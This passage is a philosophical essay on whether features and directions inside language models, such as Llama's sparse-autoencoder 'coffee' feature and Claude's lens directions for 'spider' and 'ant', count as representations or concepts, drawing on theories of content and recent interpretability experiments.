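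But this reply gives up Churchland's claim that a concept's meaning is its position in the space. Fodor and Lepore ask why causes should determine what the dimensions mean but not what every other state means. If red things give the redness dimension its content, dogs could give the concept "dog" its content directly, wherever that concept lies in the space. A defender of Churchland can answer that position still explains how people use a concept, including why they confuse wolves with dogs more often than with chairs and why some dogs seem more typical than others. On this answer, though, position doesn't explain what the concept is about.

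Causes don't fully determine what a state represents either. As Williams and colleagues note, a theory of content has to explain why a state represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Networks sometimes classify horses as zebras, so both animals can cause the "zebra" state. If everything that causes a state is part of its content, the state represents "zebra or zebra-like horse" and the network never makes a mistake.

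Many philosophers think content depends on both structure and use. Structural accounts, as Townsend (2023) describes them, hold that relations between representations correspond to relations between the things represented, as distances on a map correspond to distances between towns. Nicholas Shea adds that this correspondence contributes to content only if the system exploits it, meaning that the relation between internal states affects what the system does and the corresponding relation in the world matters for the system's success. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together. If the rat uses this pattern to plan its routes, the pattern can represent which places are close to each other.

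Shea's condition answers Newman's objection, because nobody's success depends on an arbitrary numbering of cups. It also excludes distances in a network that its later layers don't use. A successful intervention that moves an activation along a curve is therefore better evidence of representation than the curve's shape alone. But under this condition, structure has content only together with a task, so the same structure could represent different things in systems that use it differently. Shea also had to answer the philosopher Frances Egan, who argues that contents explain nothing on his account. For the weekday circle, the worry would be that once we know how each state causes the next one and the output, saying that the states represent days adds nothing to the explanation.

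The philosopher Robert Cummins also bases representation on shared structure, but he rejects the condition that the system must exploit it. Someone who uses a city map only to get from home to work still has a map that shows all the other streets, and could learn to use it for other journeys. Similarly, a network could contain information that it doesn't yet use. This fits the finding that probes often detect information with no known effect on a model's output. But without Shea's condition, Cummins needs another way to answer Newman and exclude invented relations like the order of the cups.

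### Models trained only on text

Causes matter especially for language models trained only on text, because colours and dogs never act on them directly. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. On this view, a model may learn how "red" relates to "orange" and "blue", but nothing connects the whole structure to colours.

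The opposing view is that the model is connected to colours through the people who write about them. Writers describe tomatoes as red because they have seen tomatoes, so the patterns in their texts depend indirectly on the colours. People also think about many things they know only from reading, such as Napoleon or the Big Bang. A critic can answer that readers understand these descriptions because they have perceived other people and other explosions, whereas the model has perceived nothing.

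The alignment results weaken Harnad's comparison in one respect. A model trained only on text can have a structure irregular enough to be matched, at least roughly, with images, so the structure doesn't fit every subject equally well. But researchers did the matching, not the text models, and they tested it mainly on captions that people wrote while looking at pictures. Whether this indirect connection through human writers is enough for content depends on which theory of content is right, and a better match between the spaces would not settle that question.

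## Whether a model's features work as concepts

A state can represent something without being a concept of it. The height of the mercury in a thermometer represents the temperature, but the thermometer does not have the concept of temperature. Philosophers require more of a concept than a reliable link to the world, and researchers have tested whether language models' features meet some of these further requirements.

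### What a concept lets a thinker do

Someone who has the concept of coffee can sort new cases, such as recognising an unfamiliar drink as a kind of coffee. They can infer that a cup late in the evening may keep them awake. They can combine the concept with any other they have, even in an odd thought like "the coffee is older than the mayor". They can misapply it, for instance to a cup of roasted chicory. They can also think about coffee when there is none around.

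Philosophers disagree about which of these abilities are essential. Gareth Evans held that concepts must combine freely. Under his "generality constraint", someone who can think that the coffee is hot and the soup is cold must also be able to think that the coffee is cold and the soup is hot. A pigeon that sorts pictures by colour may fail this test, so anyone who credits pigeons with concepts needs a lower standard. Fodor also stressed combination, but he denied that having a concept requires any particular inference, so on his view someone could have the concept of coffee without knowing that coffee contains caffeine.

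In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) use a shorter list of conditions from Freiesleben. On this account, part of a network represents a concept if it activates when the input contains instances of the concept, and if changing that part changes the concept's role in the output. These conditions cover sorting and some of the concept's use in inference. They don't require free combination, the possibility of error or thoughts about absent things.

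### Coffee in three languages

Ronge and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, with a dictionary of 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Each feature is a direction that can be more or less active. Another language model had labeled the features, including one in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms".

In an English passage about a café, this feature responded to words such as "coffee" and "espresso", but not to "ristretto" or "portafilter". It also responded to coffee words in German and Japanese translations of the passage. The researchers then wrote sentences with four degrees of relevance to coffee, on topics from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. The feature's average and maximum activity both rose with each increase in relevance.

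Changing the feature's strength had the effect its label predicts. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but chose coffee when the researchers strengthened the feature. Another prompt described a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. The model normally named Arabica coffee, but when the researchers suppressed the feature, it wrote about an unnamed "100% natural" product. In these examples, the feature met both of Freiesleben's conditions. A more abstract feature for regret, mourning and sadness also met them. It made the model continue with a sad story when the prompt was about the best thing that ever happened to someone.

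Ronge and colleagues also cite Anthropic's earlier finding that many features of Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same thing in text and in images. A feature that detected only the letters of a word could not respond to images, or to coffee in Japanese. But a feature for "things people order in cafés" might pass most of the same tests, so Ronge and colleagues leave open exactly which category the coffee feature sorts by.

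### From spiders to ants

Making a model write about coffee doesn't show that it draws conclusions about coffee. In Anthropic's earlier study, the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" activated features for Los Angeles, California and capitals. Ronge and colleagues object that this doesn't show how the features worked together to produce the answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) tests inference more directly, using directions that do not come from a sparse autoencoder. Its "Jacobian lens" finds one direction for each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. It estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the model's score for that word, now or later in the text, and averages the effect over 1,000 texts. The averaging favours directions that make the model ready to use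 a word in general over those that produce it in one particular context.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the direction for "spider" was strongly active in the middle layers. The researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions (for example, 3 units of "spider" and 0 of "ant" would become 0 of "spider" and 3 of "ant") and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

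The "ant" direction might already contain some of the "6" direction, in which case the researchers would have inserted the answer by accident. To check this, they also swapped the answers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first represents the animal and then works out the number of legs.

A concept should also support different conclusions depending on the question. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and did the same for months, animals and number words. The model's answer matched the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. The replacement worked best for countries and worst for number words. A person who mistook France for China would get the capital, language and continent wrong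 far more consistently. But most of the failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly active along its direction, so the lens may not have captured everything the model used.

The same information can also guide a model's behaviour without being available for inference. Gurnee and colleagues gave Spanish passages to Sonnet 4.5 and swapped its "Spanish" and "French" directions. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Passages in other languages gave similar results.

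They found a comparable difference for the number of characters in a line, which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents on a curve. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a wrapped text, no number words appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model had to state the count, number words appeared, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. A cyclist can likewise correct a lean of ten degrees without having the concept of a degree. Showing that a network uses a variable is therefore not enough to show that the variable works as a concept.

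These results may not extend to the features of sparse autoencoders, since only a small fraction of those features point close to the lens's directions. The lens also favours verbal report by design, because it selects directions by their effect on words. It is more surprising that the same directions carry intermediate conclusions. To test whether other directions would do as well, the researchers averaged the activations for each unstated intermediate step, such as "China", over many prompts. They then split this average into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the remainder from affecting the lens directions.

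### Who chases whom

The linear representation hypothesis has trouble explaining how concepts combine. If a sentence's activation is the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same activation, because the order in which vectors are added doesn't matter. Someone who couldn't tell these two thoughts apart would fail Evans's test.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks solve the problem with tensor products, which join each word to its role in the sentence. Suppose the vectors for "cats" and for subject are both (1,0), and those for "dogs" and for object are both (0,1). The tensor product multiplies every coordinate of the word by every coordinate of the role, so "cats" as subject becomes (1,0,0,0) and "dogs" as object becomes (0,0,0,1). Adding these gives (1,0,0,1)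 for "cats chase dogs". For "dogs chase cats", the sum is (0,1,1,0).

To test the proposal, McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to a network's activations, allowing any affine map at the end. They replaced the activations with the formula's output and checked whether the network still behaved the same way. This worked for several types of small network trained to manipulate lists. They also report this structure in seven large language models, and analysed one, GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. Because the formula includes an affine map, stretching a coordinate would not change whether such a structure exists.

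They also edited the network's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to change the role of "clever", and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. In another test, they fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which it was. It would have failed if the network used an unrelated vector for each pair of word and role, because the formula would have had no information about "scientist" as a subject.

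This is the best evidence here that networks combine parts systematically, but the parts are words and the researchers specified their roles. A sparse autoencoder only adds up directions, so it would need a separate direction for each noun-role pair. With 1,000 nouns and 10 roles, it would need 10,000 directions, while a tensor product needs only 1,010 vectors. If McCoy and colleagues are right, a feature for "cats as subject" would be a by-product of the autoencoder's dictionary, and the network's own parts would be "cats" and "subject". Their formula also represents only which word has which role, so it doesn't explain how "pet fish" comes to have its own typical case.

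### Absent things and mistakes

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models can represent something unrelated to the text they are producing. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the strongest word in the lens across several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the lens, followed by "seven" in later layers. Without any instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared.

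This resembles thinking about something absent, although merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Such priming could explain "orange" after a mention of citrus fruits, but it is a less likely explanation for "nine" and "seven", which the model had to calculate.

Whether a feature can be misapplied, as a concept can, is harder to test. When the researchers swapped "spider" and "ant", the model gave the wrong number of legs because its internal state represented the wrong animal. A misapplied concept should affect an answer in this way, but the researchers had introduced the mistake themselves. Natural mistakes raise the same problem as the horses that networks classify as zebras. A feature that responds to both coffee and coffins may represent something other than coffee, in which case its response to coffins may not be a mistake.

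### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues found such a case in layer 29 of Llama. A feature labeled "references to coffee" actually responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". They gave the model the beginning of a sentence about a funeral where five people lowered something. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the feature, it used words such as "casket" instead. It could still write about the object, so the feature seems to represent the letters, not coffee or coffins.

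This can happen because of how features are labelled. A language model reads samples of text in which the feature is active, writes a description, and uses it to predict the feature's activity in other samples. The label's score measures how accurate those predictions are. Suppose 99% of the texts that activate the feature are about coffee and 1% are about coffins. A random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no coffins, and the label "coffee" will fit nearly all the texts used to check it.

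Other labels failed in similar ways. A feature labelled as referring to Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". One labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not respond to "coffee" alone, but responded after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". A feature supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96% of all words and word pieces.

Steering could also be unpredictable. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and strengthening it more changed the answer to tennis. Steering with a feature labelled "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird.

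A defender of features can reply that the labels are wrong, not the features. The "coff" feature behaves consistently once we describe it correctly. Before choosing a label, labellers could test near misses, such as "coffin" for a coffee feature, and check the feature's effect on the output. Ronge and colleagues also want more attention to these effects. They point out that in Anthropic's own data, a feature's activity predicted its effect much less accurately than an estimate that took the rest of the network into account.

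This reply preserves the claim that features are real parts of the network's processing, but it weakens the comparison with concepts. A detector for "coff" sorts strings of letters and supports few conclusions about anything else. It is unclear how common such features are, because Ronge and colleagues chose individual examples and lacked the resources for a representative sample.

### One network, several dictionaries

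Even accurate labels depend on which dictionary researchers train. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with about 1 million features had one for San Francisco, a dictionary with 4 million had two, and a dictionary with 34 million had eleven. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across Llama's layers, five of them in layer 18.

They tested whether the labels of these five features describe real differences between them. For each feature, they chose ten terms that suited its label, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee. When each feature's response was measured relative to its own maximum, the matching feature responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. It is therefore hard to say which of the five, if any, is the model's concept of coffee.

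*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, lists among the known problems duplicated features and features that vary between training runs. Another problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose the activation for a robin is b + r and that for a penguin is b + p, where b stands for being a bird. A dictionary with the directions b, r and p represents a penguin with two active directions. If the dictionary contains b + p instead of p, it needs only one. Both dictionaries represent the activations exactly, but training favours the second because training rewards using few directions. The direction b, which a researcher might label "bird", is then inactive for penguins.

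Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that there is only one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without calling only one of these levels real. Similarly, different dictionaries of features may suit different purposes. People's concepts also vary in detail. A professional taster may distinguish ten kinds of coffee where most people recognise one, but both have concepts of coffee.

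This is a good reply to the San Francisco case, since a coarse and a fine division can both be accurate. It is less convincing for absorption, because leaving penguins out of "bird" is a mistake rather than a finer division. It also doesn't help with a feature that appears in one training run and has no counterpart in the next. Such a feature is more likely to be a product of the dictionary's training than part of the model.

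Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view from Williams and colleagues, holding that each network has a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour and that a good explanation must match the network's activations at every layer. This standard would rule out many dictionaries, but researchers couldn't use it to choose between the two in the penguin example from their reconstructions alone, because both match the activation exactly. They would have to find out whether later layers use b and p separately.

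### Proxies and corrections

A feature may respond to something that usually accompanies a thing instead of the thing itself, as when the "drinks" feature responds to "cup of poison". The network may not use the accompanying property at all. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Menon and colleagues on networks trained on formal languages, in which features correlated with understandable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation. Interventions can identify features that have no effect, but they can't rule out that a feature tracks a proxy, because the network may rely on that proxy.

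People also rely on proxies. Most of us recognise gold by its colour and dogs by their shape. Our concepts are also vague and vary between languages and speakers. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. If every concept had to be precise, shared by everyone and free of proxies, people would have very few concepts.

The comparison has a limit, however. When people learn that a yellow metal is pyrite, they stop calling it gold, even though it looks the same. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that people who can't tell elms from beeches can still mean different trees by the two words, because they defer to experts. What a concept applies to can therefore depend on more than the signs someone uses to apply it, and the person can recognise that those signs were misleading.

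Researchers could test for this in a model with a prompt that describes a dark, hot drink in a café and then reveals that it is roasted chicory. If the feature only detects words that often accompany coffee, it should stay active. If the model uses the feature to track what is in the cup, the feature's activity for this drink should fall, and the model should stop inferring that the drink contains caffeine. The test would have to separate the drink in the cup from the topic of coffee, since a person also thinks of coffee when told that something isn't coffee. The coffee experiments varied the surrounding words but did not include such a correction.

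### Distinctions without a human word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in 2025 that our existing vocabulary is not enough for understanding AI, and that we need new words for concepts we don't yet share with machines. The distinctions that Pierucci and colleagues call "xeno-representations" are a more extreme case, because we might not understand them even if we had words for them.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that there are far more possible distinctions than descriptions, but this doesn't help estimate how many foreign concepts a model has. Even a layer with only ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of dividing them into two groups. Nobody could describe more than a tiny share of these divisions. Ten light switches have just as many states and divisions, yet they have no concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most divisions are arbitrary and that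 only those a network reliably uses count as representations.

Their argument about research methods is stronger. Probes need labels from people, and researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by whether they can understand its features. If models also contained foreign concepts, researchers using these methods would tend to miss them or dismiss them as noise. The many familiar features in published studies are therefore weak evidence that models contain few unfamiliar ones.

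Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, more optimistically, that people can understand whatever a network has learned that works on new data. To succeed on such data, a network must exploit regularities, and a regularity can be described more briefly than a list of all the cases. But a short description isn't necessarily understandable, as they acknowledge with the example of a compressed computer file. They think their field can succeed only if the conjecture is true, which gives researchers a reason to work on the conjecture but isn't evidence for it.

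Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures that recur across contexts and have reproducible effects, but whose descriptions all remain weak or unstable. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising cadence in music and an exception that changes the meaning of a law. "Violated expectation" would only roughly describe what these have in common.

Such a feature could also have an ordinary explanation. In Llama, Ronge and colleagues found one that responded to dangerous noise, new ideas and photography. English uses the word "exposure" for all three, so the grouping is less unfamiliar than it looks. An unstable label may also mean that the dictionary has merged several familiar features. Researchers would have to rule out such explanations before calling a feature foreign.

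A distinction that sorted new cases, supported inferences and combined freely with others would meet the philosophers' criteria for a concept, whether or not people had a word for it. A confirmed case would therefore count against the claim that a model's concepts are the same as ours, but not against the claim that its features are concepts.

### Three meanings of the comparison

People who call a feature a concept may be making one of three claims. The strongest is that the feature does everything a person's concept does. A weaker one is that it does some of these things, such as sorting cases and affecting conclusions. The weakest is that "concept" is only the researcher's name for a direction and implies nothing about how the network uses it.

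These claims lead to different expectations:

| Experiment | The feature is a concept | It plays some of a concept's roles | "Concept" is only a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the feature in many unrelated tasks | Answers change appropriately in almost all | They do so in some kinds of task | The label predicts the changes no better than chance |
| Put it in combinations it has not occurred in before | The model treats them like familiar ones | Only some combinations work | The label is no guide to the result |
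| Reveal that the apparent coffee is chicory | The feature and the model's inferences both adjust | Only one of them adjusts | The feature keeps following the surrounding words |
| Train another dictionary | A matching feature or group of features returns | The match is partial | The label has no stable counterpart |

The last row tests whether researchers have found a part of the model, and the others test what that part does. Researchers should write down the label's predictions before running the experiments. Otherwise they can adjust the label to fit the results, as when "coffee" becomes "coff". They also need to compare the feature with unlabelled directions of the same strength, because any large enough change to an activation can alter the output.

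Existing evidence counts against the weakest claim for some directions. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the model's answer in the way one would expect from the names, and similar swaps work too often for chance to be a plausible explanation. For most features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the weakest claim is still a reasonable starting point until someone tests them individually.

The strongest claim has much less support, because the successful tests were on different kinds of representation. The coffee feature in layer 18 sorts words in three languages and affects what the model writes. The lens directions carry intermediate conclusions and can represent things unrelated to the current text. The vectors for words and roles combine in new ways. To test the claim directly, researchers could apply every test on the list to a single feature, such as the one for coffee. They could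 insert it where the model has to infer an unnamed drink, see whether it distinguishes who is drinking coffee from who is only selling it, and check whether it responds to corrections.
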